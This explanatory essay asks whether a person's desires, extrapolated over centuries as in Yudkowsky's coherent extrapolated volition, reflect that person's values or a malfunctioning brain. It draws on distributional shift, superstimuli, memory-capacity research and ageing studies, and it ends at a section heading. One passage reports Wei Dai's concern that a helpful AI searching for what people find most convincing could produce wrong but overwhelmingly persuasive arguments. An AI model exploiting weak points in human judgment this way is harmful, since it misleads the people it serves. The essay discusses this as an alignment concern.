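# Whether Desires Extrapolated over Centuries Show a Person's Values or a Malfunctioning Brain

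## The question and the terms it needs

A person's extrapolated volition is what that person would want under better conditions, such as knowing more or having far longer to think. Extrapolation is the process of working out what that is. Some writers on advanced artificial intelligence have proposed that a very capable system should serve these wants instead of simply doing what people tell it. The best-known version of the proposal is in Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), a paper for the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky imagines extrapolating present-day people so far that we could not understand the resulting minds. He supposes an 80% probability that these distant future selves place a huge value on cheesecake, for no reason we can comprehend.

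Perhaps the future selves understand more than we do. They have learned and thought for longer than anybody ever has, and may have found that cheesecake matters in a way we can't understand, just as a small child can't understand what adults get out of a string quartet. Or perhaps their brains have malfunctioned. No human brain has ever had to run for a thousand years, and one that did might get stuck on cheesecake. The fixation would then have nothing to do with what the person cares about.

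Yudkowsky does not choose between these readings, and he did not need to for his purpose. He was arguing for caution, on the grounds that such a forecast may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake but is probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that already exist. Anyone who wants to know what a person's values are has to choose. This report calls a desire a value if it belongs to what the person cares about, and a malfunction (informally, a mental bug) if it comes from a fault in the processes that form desires. Nobody can recognise either one from these definitions alone, and how to do so is in dispute.

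Yudkowsky also allows that the forecast could be wrong, and that the person would never have come to want cheesecake. Such an error would be a serious problem for anyone building the system, but it is separate from the puzzle about cheesecake, which would remain even if the forecast were perfect.

### Fred and the two boxes

Yudkowsky explains volition with the example of a man called Fred, who faces two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A because he guesses it is there, but it is in box B. Fred's decision is for box A, but his volition, in Yudkowsky's usage, is for box B. A friend who knows where the diamond is and gives him box A has done what he asked without helping him.

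Yudkowsky gives four reasons why giving Fred box A does not help him. Fred will be disappointed when he opens it. He will predictably wish he had chosen box B, which would have satisfied him. He wanted the box with the diamond in it, and "box A" was only his guess at which box that was. And if he had known where the diamond was, he would have chosen box B.

In the two-box case all four answers agree, so it hardly matters which is the real explanation. In the cheesecake case they disagree. The future self would be pleased to have the cheesecake and sorry to miss it, so the answers about disappointment and regret favour the cheesecake, but a malfunctioning brain would react the same way. The answer about what Fred wanted all along gives no support, because nobody can point to anything Fred already wants, as he wanted the diamond, that cheesecake would be an overlooked way to get.

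Yudkowsky then makes the case harder. Fred is now a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence, and the question is what his volition implies about how a benevolent AI should be coded. To answer it, Fred would need to learn whole disciplines unknown to his people, gain new skills, and answer moral questions he does not yet know how to ask. That would take years, and chance events along the way could produce different Freds. Yudkowsky wonders whether today's Fred would recognise any of them. Some of Fred's wishes, however, carry over without this education. He may not know what a paperclip is, but he would not want a machine to cover the solar system with them.

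Yudkowsky uses the word "dynamic" for any procedure that takes in facts about Fred and yields a verdict on what he would want. He warns that the name guarantees nothing, since it could also be given to a procedure that imagines Fred replaced by a potted plant and decodes the waving of the leaves. Fred would object to that procedure, and the same objection may apply to a very long extrapolation. If a thousand years of thinking leaves something in Fred's place that no longer works as he did, it is not obvious that its desires have a better claim to be his than the plant's do.

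### Coherent extrapolated volition

The full proposal, usually abbreviated CEV, covers humankind and not just Fred. Under it, an AI should act on what we would want if we had more knowledge, could think faster, came closer to being the people we wish we were, and had "grown up farther together".

The diamond case falls under the clause about knowing more. The example for thinking faster is someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but who after another week's thought would see, and prefer, a simple way using three ropes and a teddy bear. Yudkowsky extends this clause well beyond an extra week of thought, to cover thinking better as well as faster, including what a mind would do with more neurons.

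Being more the people we wished we were is harder to pin down. Yudkowsky illustrates it with Fred again, who has decided to murder a man named Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. An inspection of Fred's mind shows that he simply hates Steve and that the rest is rationalisation. It also shows that Fred believes hatred is never a proper reason to kill, that he hopes to become someone who hates nobody, and that this hope will strengthen over the years. If he hated less, he would be horrified at his earlier self. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the murder out of Fred's volition. So the procedure can reject even a strong desire, but in this case it does so by a standard Fred already holds. It is much less clear which of our present standards would apply to a longing for cheesecake that we cannot understand.

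The clause about growing up together is there because people do not form their opinions alone, so the extrapolation has to include how they would argue with and influence one another. "Coherent" refers to the places where many people's extrapolated volitions agree, weighted by how strongly and consistently each person holds them. A firm wish of 10% of humanity might therefore counter a weak and confused wish of 60%. Such agreement would not do much to settle the cheesecake question, because human brains share a design. If that design fails in a characteristic way after some centuries, many people could come to agree on cheesecake because of the same fault.

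When a reader asked how the extrapolation would work, Yudkowsky answered that the ideal being approximated is to insert new knowledge into a detailed model of a mind, have the person sit and think for a year, and see what their opinion would be after growing up for fifty years. Fifty years fits inside a human life, but the clauses don't limit the extrapolation to that, and he accepts that going far enough may yield something too powerful and alien for the present person to comprehend.

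He presented this as unfinished work, remarking that parts of it went out of date within two days and that he might scrap the idea the next year. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement in an online reference work on making AI systems pursue the right goals, keeps the core idea but treats CEV as far too difficult a goal for the first advanced AI.

### Spread, muddle and distance

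Yudkowsky named three of the ways an extrapolation can be unsatisfactory. He described them as ad hoc quantities that he expected to replace with something better.

Spread is unpredictability in what a person would want. Your volition about a banana is spread if the most anyone can say is that you have a 30% chance of wanting one tomorrow, because the outcome depends on random events or on things nobody can compute.

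Muddle is self-contradiction. Suppose you would not want a banana if you got one tomorrow, but would complain indignantly if you did not. Learning more about you would not help anyone decide whether to give you one, because you would be dissatisfied either way.

Distance measures how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated desire to you as you are now, and how firm the steps leading to it were. At a short distance, you would readily agree once you heard the explanation, as Fred would about box B. At a medium distance, you would need long education and argument before it became obvious in retrospect. Yudkowsky's example is Fred's change of heart about Steve. At a long distance, you would find the desire completely incomprehensible, not merely outrageous. He thinks people dealing with one another should seldom go beyond short distances. In his view, if Fred has heard the argument and still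 disagrees, his friends should accept that, because people are bad at extrapolating their friends' desires and too fond of interfering for their friends' own good.

In these terms the cheesecake case has a moderate spread (80% is well above even odds), no muddle that Yudkowsky mentions, and an enormous distance. None of these measures can tell us whether the change is growth or breakdown. A fault can be highly predictable, and a person with one can be perfectly consistent in what they want. Distance looks more promising but doesn't settle the question either, because it measures how hard a desire is to explain to us, and wise and broken desires could both be very hard to explain.

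### Reasons to extrapolate at all

People's present wishes often rest on mistakes, so an AI that avoided this trouble by sticking to what they want now could serve them badly. Someone might ask for orange juice without knowing that the juice in the refrigerator is poisonous. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, a companion page on the underlying ethical theory, gives an example of a mistake about oneself, in which a man campaigns to outlaw green shoes and is convinced that he does it out of goodness. He would drop the campaign if he could see how much of it is bitterness towards the people who wear them.

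A stronger reason is permanence. A powerful AI with a fixed list of goals would bind the future to whatever its makers believed on the day they wrote the list. Arbital gives the example of ancient Greeks instructing a superintelligence to bring about glorious deaths in battle. A modern programmer who writes in "liberal democratic values" is better placed than the Greeks, but would probably want to adjust the definition after more discussion, and would not want to be stuck with the first draft a million years later. Yudkowsky expects that if he wrote down ten inalienable rights, he would get at least three wrong. He also thinks a short list would fail even if every item on it were right, because human psychology contains hundreds of drives and the machine would disregard any the list left out. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2010), a paper that shares Yudkowsky's title, Nick Tarleton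 also concludes that we should build a system to discover what goals we would want it to have on reflection, rather than program in any one moral theory.

History also gives us a reason not to dismiss the cheesecake out of hand. Yudkowsky asks how an American of 1800 would have reacted to the America of 2000, and suggests that even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. Their horror was no evidence that their descendants' minds had gone wrong. The comparison is imperfect, because the abolitionists would have understood what they saw, while we do not understand the cheesecake. Still, if past generations could have ruled out every future desire that seemed wrong to them, they would have prevented a good deal of moral progress.

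### Why a thousand-year forecast is no guide

Arbital gives two reasons why an AI should not simply predict what civilisation will think in a thousand years and act on that now, in the hope that people's values will have improved. First, the AI would itself influence what people come to think, so there is no independent future opinion to consult. Second, if the AI did nothing, people might by then have "accidentally blissed themselves out while trying to modify their own brains". As the page notes, not every change is an improvement. The blissed-out civilisation would presumably have no complaints about its condition, so its opinion would be a poor guide.

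The alternative is to count only changes of mind that come from learning facts, considering more arguments, or understanding oneself better. The companion page in Arbital adds that the arguments must not be "hacking my brain". Certain patterns of rotating spirals on a screen might change your mind, but they are not arguments. Similarly, a pill that made you think it right to murder children would not make it right, and your approval of its effects afterwards would not be a reason to recommend it.

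This handles people who damage themselves by tampering with their brains well enough, but it handles the cheesecake case less well. An extrapolated person might swallow no pills, see no spirals, and encounter only true facts and sound arguments for a thousand years. That thinking still has to happen in a brain, or in an accurate model of one, and its length alone might do to the brain what the pill would have done. Each step on its own would then look like learning, but the person would end up wanting cheesecake because of a fault in the brain.

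### Emulation

One could try to find out by running such a brain and watching. An emulation is a computer simulation of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to think as that person does. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, use the example of a diary to distinguish an emulation from a looser imitation. A language model trained on someone's diary may reproduce their style and opinions convincingly, but if you ask it about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely make one up. An emulation would reproduce the inner causes of the person's behaviour, so it would either retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The diary model is close to useless for a question about desires in the year 3000, since it is likely to fail in situations unlike those in the diary.

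No emulation of a human being exists. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the largest piece of human brain that researchers have mapped down to individual synapses is about one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole. It contains some 16,000 cells, and people had fully checked the computer's tracing of only 104 neurons. Work on fruit flies is much further along. In 2026 the company Eon Systems said it had connected an emulation of a fly's brain, with more than 125,000 neurons, to a simulated body, though The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* notes that the company had not released the part that was new. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, an essay whose author also wrote a 175-page study of the subject, predicts the first human brain on a computer within the next few decades but not the next few years.

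Even a perfect emulation of a person would leave part of the problem unsolved, because it would reproduce the brain's faults along with the other causes of the person's behaviour. Someone who ran it for a thousand simulated years could learn that the person ends up wanting cheesecake, but would still have to work out whether that desire reflected the person's values or a malfunction.

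## How extrapolation takes a brain beyond the conditions it was tested in

Human brains evolved for lives of a few decades, spent among other people, in a world that changed at a pace they could follow. They still mostly work in cities, laboratories and spacecraft. The tested domain is the range of conditions and lifespans in which human brains have evolved or been observed to work. Nobody knows exactly where it ends, but a life of a thousand years is well outside it.

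### Distributional shift

Engineers who build learning systems face a similar problem, called distributional shift. A system's training distribution is how often each kind of case appears among the examples it learns from. Distributional shift is a difference between that distribution and the one the system encounters later. A speech recogniser trained on clean recordings does badly with noisy ones, and often assigns high confidence to its wrong answers. A robot trained to clean factory floors may use the same harsh chemicals in an office, or try to wash an office dog with soap. If these systems could detect the shift, they could stop and ask a person for help, but often they can't.

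Engineers can sometimes correct for the shift by giving more weight to training examples that are typical of the new conditions. If the right answer to any given case has stayed the same, they can weight each example by p*(x)/p₀(x), where p₀(x) is the probability of meeting case x in training and p*(x) is its probability later on. The method becomes less reliable as the two distributions move apart, because a few rare examples then get enormous weights. Where p₀(x) is zero, there are no examples to weight. The method therefore can't show how a person would soundly judge things in their nine-hundredth year, since we have no examples of judgment at that age.

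Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about philosophical problems in AI safety, argues that human value judgments probably have the same weakness. He had already assumed that people have something like software bugs, which make them behave badly in a few unusual cases. The comparison with machine learning persuaded him that the problem is worse, and that people behave sensibly only in a small region of possible situations, with borders that are hard to define, and badly in much of what surrounds it. He thinks even a helpful AI might give people so much power, or put them in such novel circumstances, that their moral development couldn't keep up and their value judgments became essentially random.

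This is an analogy, and Dai has no measurement of how large the sensible region is. Another safety researcher agreed that some situations would make people behave badly, but doubted that the comparison added much, since the details of the problem and its possible remedies are quite different in people. The size of the region matters a great deal for extrapolation, because a long extrapolation might by luck miss the bugs if they are rare, but almost any long extrapolation will leave the sensible region if it is small.

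### What each operation takes away

Extrapolation combines several operations, and each removes a different condition of ordinary life. Adding facts removes ignorance, and ignorance limits what a person can want. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer, who cares about hunting well and becoming chief, with a computer scientist who is curious about Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. The scientist wants to know whether a large random board could end up with every cell off. The hunter-gatherer would find this interest about as baffling as we find the cheesecake, but nobody would say that the scientist's brain has failed.

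New facts can also leave an old value with nothing to apply to. Dai imagines a robot that pictures the world as a flat grid of coloured cells and wants fewer blue ones. The world contains no such grid, so it is hard to say what the robot wants. Someone who cares about the total amount of happiness in the universe would have a similar problem if they learned that no such quantity exists. They could adopt a substitute, but their original value may not determine which one.

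A normal lifespan limits how much can build up in a mind, and extrapolating over centuries removes that limit. People accumulate memories for only some decades, so there was no selection pressure for brains that could store ten times as many. Small tendencies also have limited time to grow. Suppose, for illustration, that a liking for cheesecake strengthens by 1% a year. It would double in 70 years and grow about 21,000-fold in 1,000. No one knows whether any human desire behaves like this, since studies of ageing cover only the first century or so, but a flaw this slight could have gone unnoticed in every life so far.

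Speeding up a simulated brain is harmless if every part of it and its surroundings speed up in the same proportion, since the person inside should notice nothing. Trouble starts when something stays at the old pace, because the brain has no master clock. It keeps time by the firing of its neurons and learns partly from how soon one event follows another. Cole Wyeth, who has proposed making AI safe by building it around emulations of people, grants that someone could run an emulation 10,000 times faster than everything else until it went insane. At that speed, a day outside would feel like 27 years, and a friend who took one second to answer a question would keep the emulation waiting for nearly three hours. Wyeth thinks any competent scheme would avoid this. Simulating the surroundings at the same speed would avoid it, but a thousand years of life would then pass in about five weeks of ordinary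 time, leaving people outside little chance to notice that something had gone wrong.

Each part of the brain is adapted to the others as they are now, but self-modification, such as the extra neurons that Yudkowsky allows for, would let their proportions change. The anthropologist Terrence Deacon has argued that some symptoms of Williams syndrome, a genetic condition, occur because the frontal cortex is too large relative to the rest of the brain, which makes certain social emotions too dominant. Children with the condition can be very gregarious and lack the ordinary fear of strangers. If Deacon is right, a change in proportions alone can change whom a person wants to be near.

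Brains tolerate some alteration. People with extreme brain damage sometimes learn to compensate, and a brain can put neglected regions to new uses, so enlarging a brain over years, giving it time to adapt, might be safe. But those recoveries follow a single injury to an otherwise ordinary brain. An extrapolation might make dozens of changes, each to a brain that earlier changes had already made less like any brain tested, and it could eventually fail to adapt.

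The last operation changes the company a person keeps. Yudkowsky proposes extrapolating people together partly because he expects them to make one another nicer. Isolation also harms people well within a normal lifespan. He suspects that taking a six-month-old's wishes too literally would produce a sort of super-infant that never became an adult human, because the plan for growing up is in an infant's genes and parents, not in its mind at that age.

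Extrapolating everyone together gives each person company, but if the same people continue for a thousand years, they could still all drift in one direction. In ordinary history, old people die, and children start afresh and find their elders' obsessions ridiculous. The extrapolated group would have no such newcomers to object.

### Bad judgment, bad inputs and breakdown

These operations can produce different kinds of failure. In the mildest kind, the brain works as well as it ever did but has no basis for judging something so new. One of Dai's readers asked what could be wrong with an arbitrary answer in such a case, since the only standard for a person's values is those values. The reader also expected to feel indifferent between two completely alien situations rather than rank them at random.

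Dai replied that some values are more arbitrary than others. A value caused by cosmic rays hitting someone's brain seems more arbitrary than one they learned as a child or can justify philosophically, and he thinks the results of random extrapolation are closer to the first kind. He conceded part of the point about indifference. People judge their mental models of situations, and they may be unable to form a model of a situation that is alien enough. Indifference would be a fairly safe way to fail, but the cheesecake case is more troubling because the future self has strong desires.

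A different failure occurs when an input exploits a weakness in an otherwise working brain. Biologists have studied this in animals using supernormal stimuli, or superstimuli, which *An Attempt to Explain Visual Aesthetic Appreciation* defines as stimuli that draw a stronger response than the natural one for which the response evolved. The classic example is an Australian beetle of the genus *Julodimorpha*, whose males try to mate with discarded beer bottles. According to *How urbanization affects sexual communication*, Gwynne and Rentz, the biologists who described the behaviour, suggested that the sheen of the glass resembles the colour and markings of a large female's wing cases. For most of the species' history, a male that pursued whatever looked most like a large female would have found a female.

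Preferences can extend beyond the range found in nature because this has never been harmful. *Structural manipulations of a shelter resource reveal underlying preference functions* tested fish that live in empty snail shells by offering them printed replicas with features up to three standard deviations above the average shell. Most commonly, the fish's preference kept rising to the end of the tested range. The study suggests that such preferences may arise where choosing a slightly exaggerated shell helps the fish more than choosing an over-exaggerated one harms it. Shells that extreme are so rare in the wild that the fish can hardly ever act on the full preference.

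Not every exaggerated signal works, however. *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care* reports an experiment that played the begging calls of cuckoo chicks to barn swallows. The parents were expected to bring more food, but they did not, and the males brought less. A plausible explanation for why a brain would have a particular weakness is therefore not enough to show that it has one.

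*An Attempt to Explain Visual Aesthetic Appreciation* points out that makers of chocolate tune its sugar and fat for maximum effect. Cheesecake also contains sugar and fat, which would explain an ordinary fondness for it, but hardly a value so large and strange that no present-day person could understand it.

Dai expects that reasoning also has superstimuli, which are arguments that are extremely persuasive but wrong. An AI might produce them while sincerely trying to help, because searching for whatever people would most like or find most convincing is in effect also searching for the places where their judgment fails. Yudkowsky touches on a related danger when he says that an extrapolation need not seek out "the most appealing trash-talk TV show". A longer extrapolation makes the problem worse, because a person who lives for a thousand years hears far more arguments, and it takes only one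 to persuade them to stop listening to any others.

In the remaining kind of failure, the brain itself breaks down. A memory system might fill up, or a region might fall out of sync with neighbouring regions after an enlargement, and the person's judgment could then go wrong even about familiar things. This is the clearest case of a malfunction, because the male beetle's eyes and instincts work as they always did, and someone with no basis for a judgment may have nothing wrong with their brain.

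### Why good things part at the extremes

A person can also arrive at an extreme and peculiar desire through what looks more like following their own values too far. In *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life*, Scott Alexander (2018) starts from the fact that even when two qualities are strongly correlated, the person with the most of one rarely has the most of the other. People with strong arms usually have a strong grip, but in the data he shows, the person with the strongest arm does not have the strongest grip.

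Suppose that pleasure and achievement, each measured in standard deviations from the average, have a correlation of 0.8 across human lives. If the relation is linear, people who are 1 unit above average in pleasure will typically be 0.8 units above average in achievement, a gap of 0.2. For people 5 units above average in pleasure, typical achievement is 4 units above average, a gap of 1. The most pleasant life possible will therefore tend to be less exceptional in achievement than in pleasure, though still well above average.

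That assumes the correlation holds at the extremes, but with enough technology it might not. The invented scores below add two lives that nobody could lead today.

| Life | Pleasure | Achievement |
|---|---|---|
| Prison and chronic pain | 2 | 1 |
| A steady job and a few friends | 5 | 6 |
| A happy family and work that goes well | 9 | 8 |
| Endless drugged bliss | 100 | 0 |
| Centuries of joyless invention | 0 | 100 |

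A person who judges lives purely by pleasure and another who judges them purely by achievement would rank the first three lives in the same order. They could agree for decades about how people should live without discovering that they mean different things by a good life. They would disagree about the last two lives, because the one that each ranks best of all five is the one the other ranks worst.

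Alexander thinks we learn words such as "happiness" from examples that fit more than one definition. A child hears that the millionaire with the loving family is happy and that the prisoner in pain is not. Those examples fit a definition based on positive emotion and one based on satisfaction with life equally well. Different survey questions already produce different rankings of countries. Scandinavians come top when people rate their lives from 0 to 10, Latin Americans when people report how much positive emotion they feel, and Africans when people report how meaningful their lives are.

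He believes morality works the same way, and compares it to the train lines around San Francisco. Several lines share a track for a while, so it makes no difference which one you take on that stretch, but they later split and end on opposite sides of the map. Moral theories lead to the same judgments that giving to charity is good and stealing from the poor is bad, but taken to their limits, they recommend worlds that followers of the other theories would find appalling. Someone who has always followed all of these theories at once will find every one of those worlds repugnant.

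In the discussion below Alexander's essay, one reader took that repugnance as a sign that people have a definite moral system, since without one they would presumably not care about either outcome. Another replied that people can have strong immediate reactions without having reached a considered judgment. I doubt that repugnance alone can settle which reader is right, because a person might feel it towards every option.

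*Contra Scott Alexander's "The Tails Coming Apart as Metaphor for Life"* objects that positive emotion and meaning also conflict in ordinary life, because the most meaningful lives involve a constant fight against adversity. If so, people have more practice with the conflict than Alexander allows. But the essay also claims a perfect trade-off, with one unit of positive emotion lost for each unit of meaning gained, which is hard to reconcile with the many people who have very little of either.

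The cheesecake case could therefore fall somewhere between wisdom and a broken brain. The future self may have pursued one thing the person already cared about into conditions where it no longer goes together with the other things they cared about. This could happen even if every part of the brain worked properly. Whether the result still counts as the person's value would then depend on how much those other things mattered to them, which they may never have had to decide.

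### Whether instinct or reflection is the safeguard

Dai counts moral and philosophical reflection among people's built-in safety mechanisms. A commenter called cousin_it disagreed, arguing that reflection leads people in all directions and is unsafe, and that low-level instincts keep it in check. For example, someone's grand theory of society may imply that killing a whole class of people will bring about a golden age, while they feel instinctively that killing so many people is wrong.

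Dai answered that gut instincts come from a very narrow range of experience and can't be trusted outside it. He asked cousin_it to imagine playing a game on a very powerful computer and discovering that the game has accidentally evolved creatures that seem to be sentient. He asked whether it is all right to shut the game down, whether saving it first helps, and whether saving it still helps if you never intend to restart it. He also asked what changes if you can't save the game but could recreate the same creatures from a stored number, or if identical copies are already running elsewhere in the galaxy or on the same machine. Most people will have little gut instinct about several of these questions. Dai pointed out that leaving the game running isn't a safe default, because if shutting it down is fine, the computer may be using resources that could do more good elsewhere.

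The game is also hard to judge on reflection. One reader proposed a principle from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, that the great wrong is the irreversible destruction of unique knowledge and experience. By that standard, you may shut the game down if you save it and there is some chance of resuming it, and identical copies are expendable when resources are short. Dai tested the principle on a universe that contains only two isolated computers, with one creature in each. One creature can press a button that blows up the other computer and earns the presser a small reward. Aaronson words the principle in terms of what society is deprived of. The creature never had access to what the other one knew, so it loses nothing by pressing, and the principle gives it no reason not to. The reader replied that the principle was meant for a variety of real situations, not every imaginable one. As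 with the train lines, a rule that works well in familiar cases gives a bad answer in a new one.

The two examples conflict less than they seem to. People have thousands of years of experience with killing, so the theorist's instinct about it is worth considering, but they have none with saved copies of artificial creatures. Dai later came to see instinct and reasoning as checks on each other, since a person feels confused when the two conflict. He added that this check can fail when both are wrong in the same direction, as when people reason towards what they already wish to believe, or when a person is so confident in one that it overrides the other. He suggests Nazism and cults as cases where people have exploited such failures in others.

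Another researcher accepted that quick, intuitive judgments would be horribly wrong in unfamiliar environments, but had more confidence in explicit reasoning. It has generalised well to conditions far outside those in which humans evolved. Hunter-gatherers' brains proved capable of calculus and spaceflight without evolving further for either. The machine-learning systems in Dai's comparison, by contrast, can fail on inputs very close to the ones they learned from. This difference is the best reason to doubt that the sensible region is as small as Dai fears.

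In those fields, though, people had ways of finding out when they were wrong. A rocket built on bad physics blows up, and other mathematicians can check a proof. Moral reasoning has had weaker checks, mostly other people's objections and the experience of living with the results, and these have been applied only to people who live for less than about a century. Someone who has spent nine hundred years reasoning towards cheesecake may have no similarly clear way to discover a mistake.

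## What is known about human minds over long spans of time

Nobody has observed a human mind at the age of two hundred, let alone nine hundred. The longest life that researchers have verified is that of Jeanne Calment, a Frenchwoman who was born in 1875 and died in 1997, aged 122 years and 164 days. Some researchers dispute the record because they suspect that her daughter took over her identity. If they are right, the record passes to Kane Tanaka of Japan, who died at 119. In either case, the evidence ends at about 120 years.

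The few people of such ages whom psychologists have tested did well. Karen Ritchie examined Calment at 118 and found no dementia. Her verbal memory and fluency were about as good as those of people in their eighties and nineties with similar schooling. Hendrikje van Andel-Schipper, a Dutch woman, scored above the average for healthy people of 60 to 75 when she was 112 and 113, and after her death at 115 pathologists found almost no sign of Alzheimer's disease in her brain. A human brain can therefore work for well over a century. But these women outlived almost everyone else, and most people whose brains failed sooner died before anyone could test them at that age. The tests also measured memory and attention, and nobody checked whether the women's desires still made sense as their own, which is what matters for the cheesecake.

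### How much a brain can store

The memory of a person who lived for a thousand years might fill up. Landauer (1986), in *How Much Do People Remember?*, estimated how much information a normal adult retains from experience. According to Merkle (1988), in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*, Landauer reviewed experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures, or listened to words or short passages of music, and were tested minutes or days later. Many of the tests were multiple choice, so even a vague memory counted. To account for correct guesses, experimenters often compared these people with others who had never seen the material. Landauer then divided the amount remembered by the time spent memorising it.

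The answer was close to two bits a second for every kind of material. A bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer when both answers are equally likely. Over a lifetime, this rate gives somewhat more than 10⁹ bits, or a few hundred megabytes. Merkle thinks the estimate is probably accurate only to within a factor of ten. In *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, Mollica and Piantadosi (2019) calculate that an average English speaker has learned about 12.5 million bits of information about the language, mostly word meanings. That is around 1% of Landauer's total. They also mention that his work drew a detailed critique, to which he replied.

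At Landauer's rate of two bits a second, a person awake sixteen hours a day would store about 4 × 10¹⁰ bits in a thousand years, before any forgetting. That rate might be too low. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024) reviews measurements from most of a century and puts the information throughput of human behaviour at about 10 bits a second. Someone who kept everything at that rate would store 2 × 10¹¹ bits in a thousand years.

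Estimates of what the brain could hold are much larger. They usually start from the synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another, because learning changes their strength. Merkle cites counts of between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ synapses. Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, estimated how much one synapse can store. They searched tiny blocks of rat hippocampus, a region involved in forming new memories, for places where a fibre from one neuron touched the same branch of another neuron twice. The two synapses have had the same history of signals, so they would be the same size if the brain set their strengths with perfect precision. The sizes nearly matched in 17 such pairs. Bartol and colleagues calculated from the small differences that a synapse can have at least 26 distinguishable strengths, which is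 4.7 bits. Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024), in *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*, used a different method on the same tissue and got 24 strengths and between 4.1 and 4.6 bits, though they note that the upper figure need not apply to other synapses.

At 4 bits per synapse, the lowest count gives a capacity of 4 × 10¹³ bits. That is nearly 200 times what the thousand-year-old would have stored at the generous rate, so on these figures the memory would not be close to full.

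However, raw capacity is a poor guide to what a brain can use. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* distinguishes the information an ideal observer could read off the synapses from what a network can store and safely retrieve. *Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses* explains that in models where each synapse has only a few possible strengths, learning something well at first conflicts with forgetting it slowly. Landauer speculated that people can retrieve facts so flexibly because their brains have far more hardware than storage requires. A thousand years of memories would cut that surplus to about a fourteenth of what it is after seventy years. If he was right, recall could become rigid long before memory ran out of room.

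### Old memories and new ones

Old memories can also interfere with new ones, an effect called proactive interference. The review *Prediction in the Aging Brain* links this effect to ageing in a variety of tasks. Older adults find it harder to unlearn recent associations that no longer apply and to learn new combinations of things, but they do at least as well as younger people on general knowledge.

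How much worse older people's memory appears depends on the test. Mair, Poirier and Conway (2021), in *Age effects in autobiographical memory depend on the measure*, gave five memory tests to 20 people in their twenties or just past them and 20 people aged 66 to 82. The older group did much worse at recalling a specific event in response to a word such as "library", and the gap was about as large for recalling a list of words. They did comparatively well at describing an event from the past year or from their teens. The cue-word test mainly measures how well people search for a memory, so the older group may have had more trouble finding memories than keeping them. With 20 people in each group, the study could have missed smaller differences.

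Some memories last for most of a lifetime. In 1984 the psychologist Harry Bahrick published tests of 733 people who had learned Spanish at school up to fifty years earlier. Their knowledge declined for the first three to six years, held steady until about thirty years, and then declined again. Nobody knows how memory would hold up over several centuries. If people eventually lost their early memories, they could no longer retrace how they came to want something, such as cheesecake, or check their original reasons for wanting it.

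### Aged brains and long-used brains

None of these findings about older people separate the effects of experience from those of biological ageing, because an eighty-year-old has had eighty years of both. An emulation might have only the experience, since its makers could leave out the dying cells and stiffening arteries and keep the simulated tissue at the age of thirty indefinitely. To predict how such a mind would fare, we would need to know how much of the change in old age comes from using the brain.

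*The myth of cognitive decline* (2014) argues that much of older people's poorer performance on many tests comes from knowing more, and so having more to search through. Simulated learners with no ageing tissue showed the same pattern as they acquired knowledge. The simulations also correctly predicted that older adults would be more sensitive than younger ones to fine differences between test items. This explanation is less reassuring for an emulation than for a person in their seventies, because an emulation's knowledge would keep growing for centuries. The simulations show that learning could produce the pattern, but not that it does so in people.

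Other evidence points to aging brain tissue as a cause. The medial temporal lobe, which contains the hippocampus, shrinks in older adults, and *A Double-Edged Sword* suggests that this leads them to rely more on what they already know. That helps them remember things that fit their existing knowledge, but they also take in less detail and are worse at rejecting misleading information that fits what they know. An emulation whose simulated brain stayed thirty years old would avoid this cause of the problem.

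Both explanations could be partly right. To separate them properly, researchers would need old people with little experience or young people with centuries of it, and neither group exists. Language models left running for a long time have no ageing tissue, but findings about them may not apply to people because they don't have human brains.

### Hanson on emulations that grow rigid

In *The Age of Em* (2016), Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, describes an economy run by brain emulations, which he calls ems. He accepts that ems could escape biological ageing, but predicts that experience would still make them less flexible. Younger minds would eventually take over their work, and the older ems would retire, often to run at slower speeds.

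Hanson bases part of his case on how human minds age. Fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, declines over adult life while knowledge accumulates. He thinks some of this decline comes from the brain adapting ever more closely to particular circumstances, and would occur even without physical decay.

The other part is a comparison with software. Programmers repeatedly change a large program to meet new demands, and each change relies on earlier ones. Eventually the parts depend on one another so much that altering one breaks several others, and it becomes cheaper to start again. The computer scientist Daniel Lemire (2015) restates the idea as a law that any software system, including an advanced intelligence, becomes less flexible and more fragile over time. Filiatrault's *Software Rot & the Economics of Code* summarises Hanson's view that tidying up the code can delay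 this decline but not prevent it.

Some objections from readers of Hanson's blog appear under the heading *Can you think of exceptions?* One reader discussed the physicist Max Planck's remark that new scientific ideas win because their opponents die. All of an old scientist's knowledge belongs to the old theory, so he has a motive to defend it. That motive and an ageing brain seem to explain his stubbornness without any "rot". An emulation would not have an ageing brain but could still have the motive. Another reader distinguished systems that lose flexibility as they take in more content from systems that were never flexible enough. This reader thought the loss was frequent but not inevitable.

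The comparison with software is suggestive at best, because brains forget, and forgetting may clear away some of what would otherwise pile up. Like the memory studies, the evidence from fluid intelligence cannot separate the effects of use from those of ageing. Even if Hanson is right, his argument only partly fits the cheesecake case. A mind that had lost its flexibility would tend to keep its old desires, and would not obviously acquire an enormous new one. But if it did acquire a fixation by accident, it would have trouble getting rid of that fixation.

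### How far values and personality change

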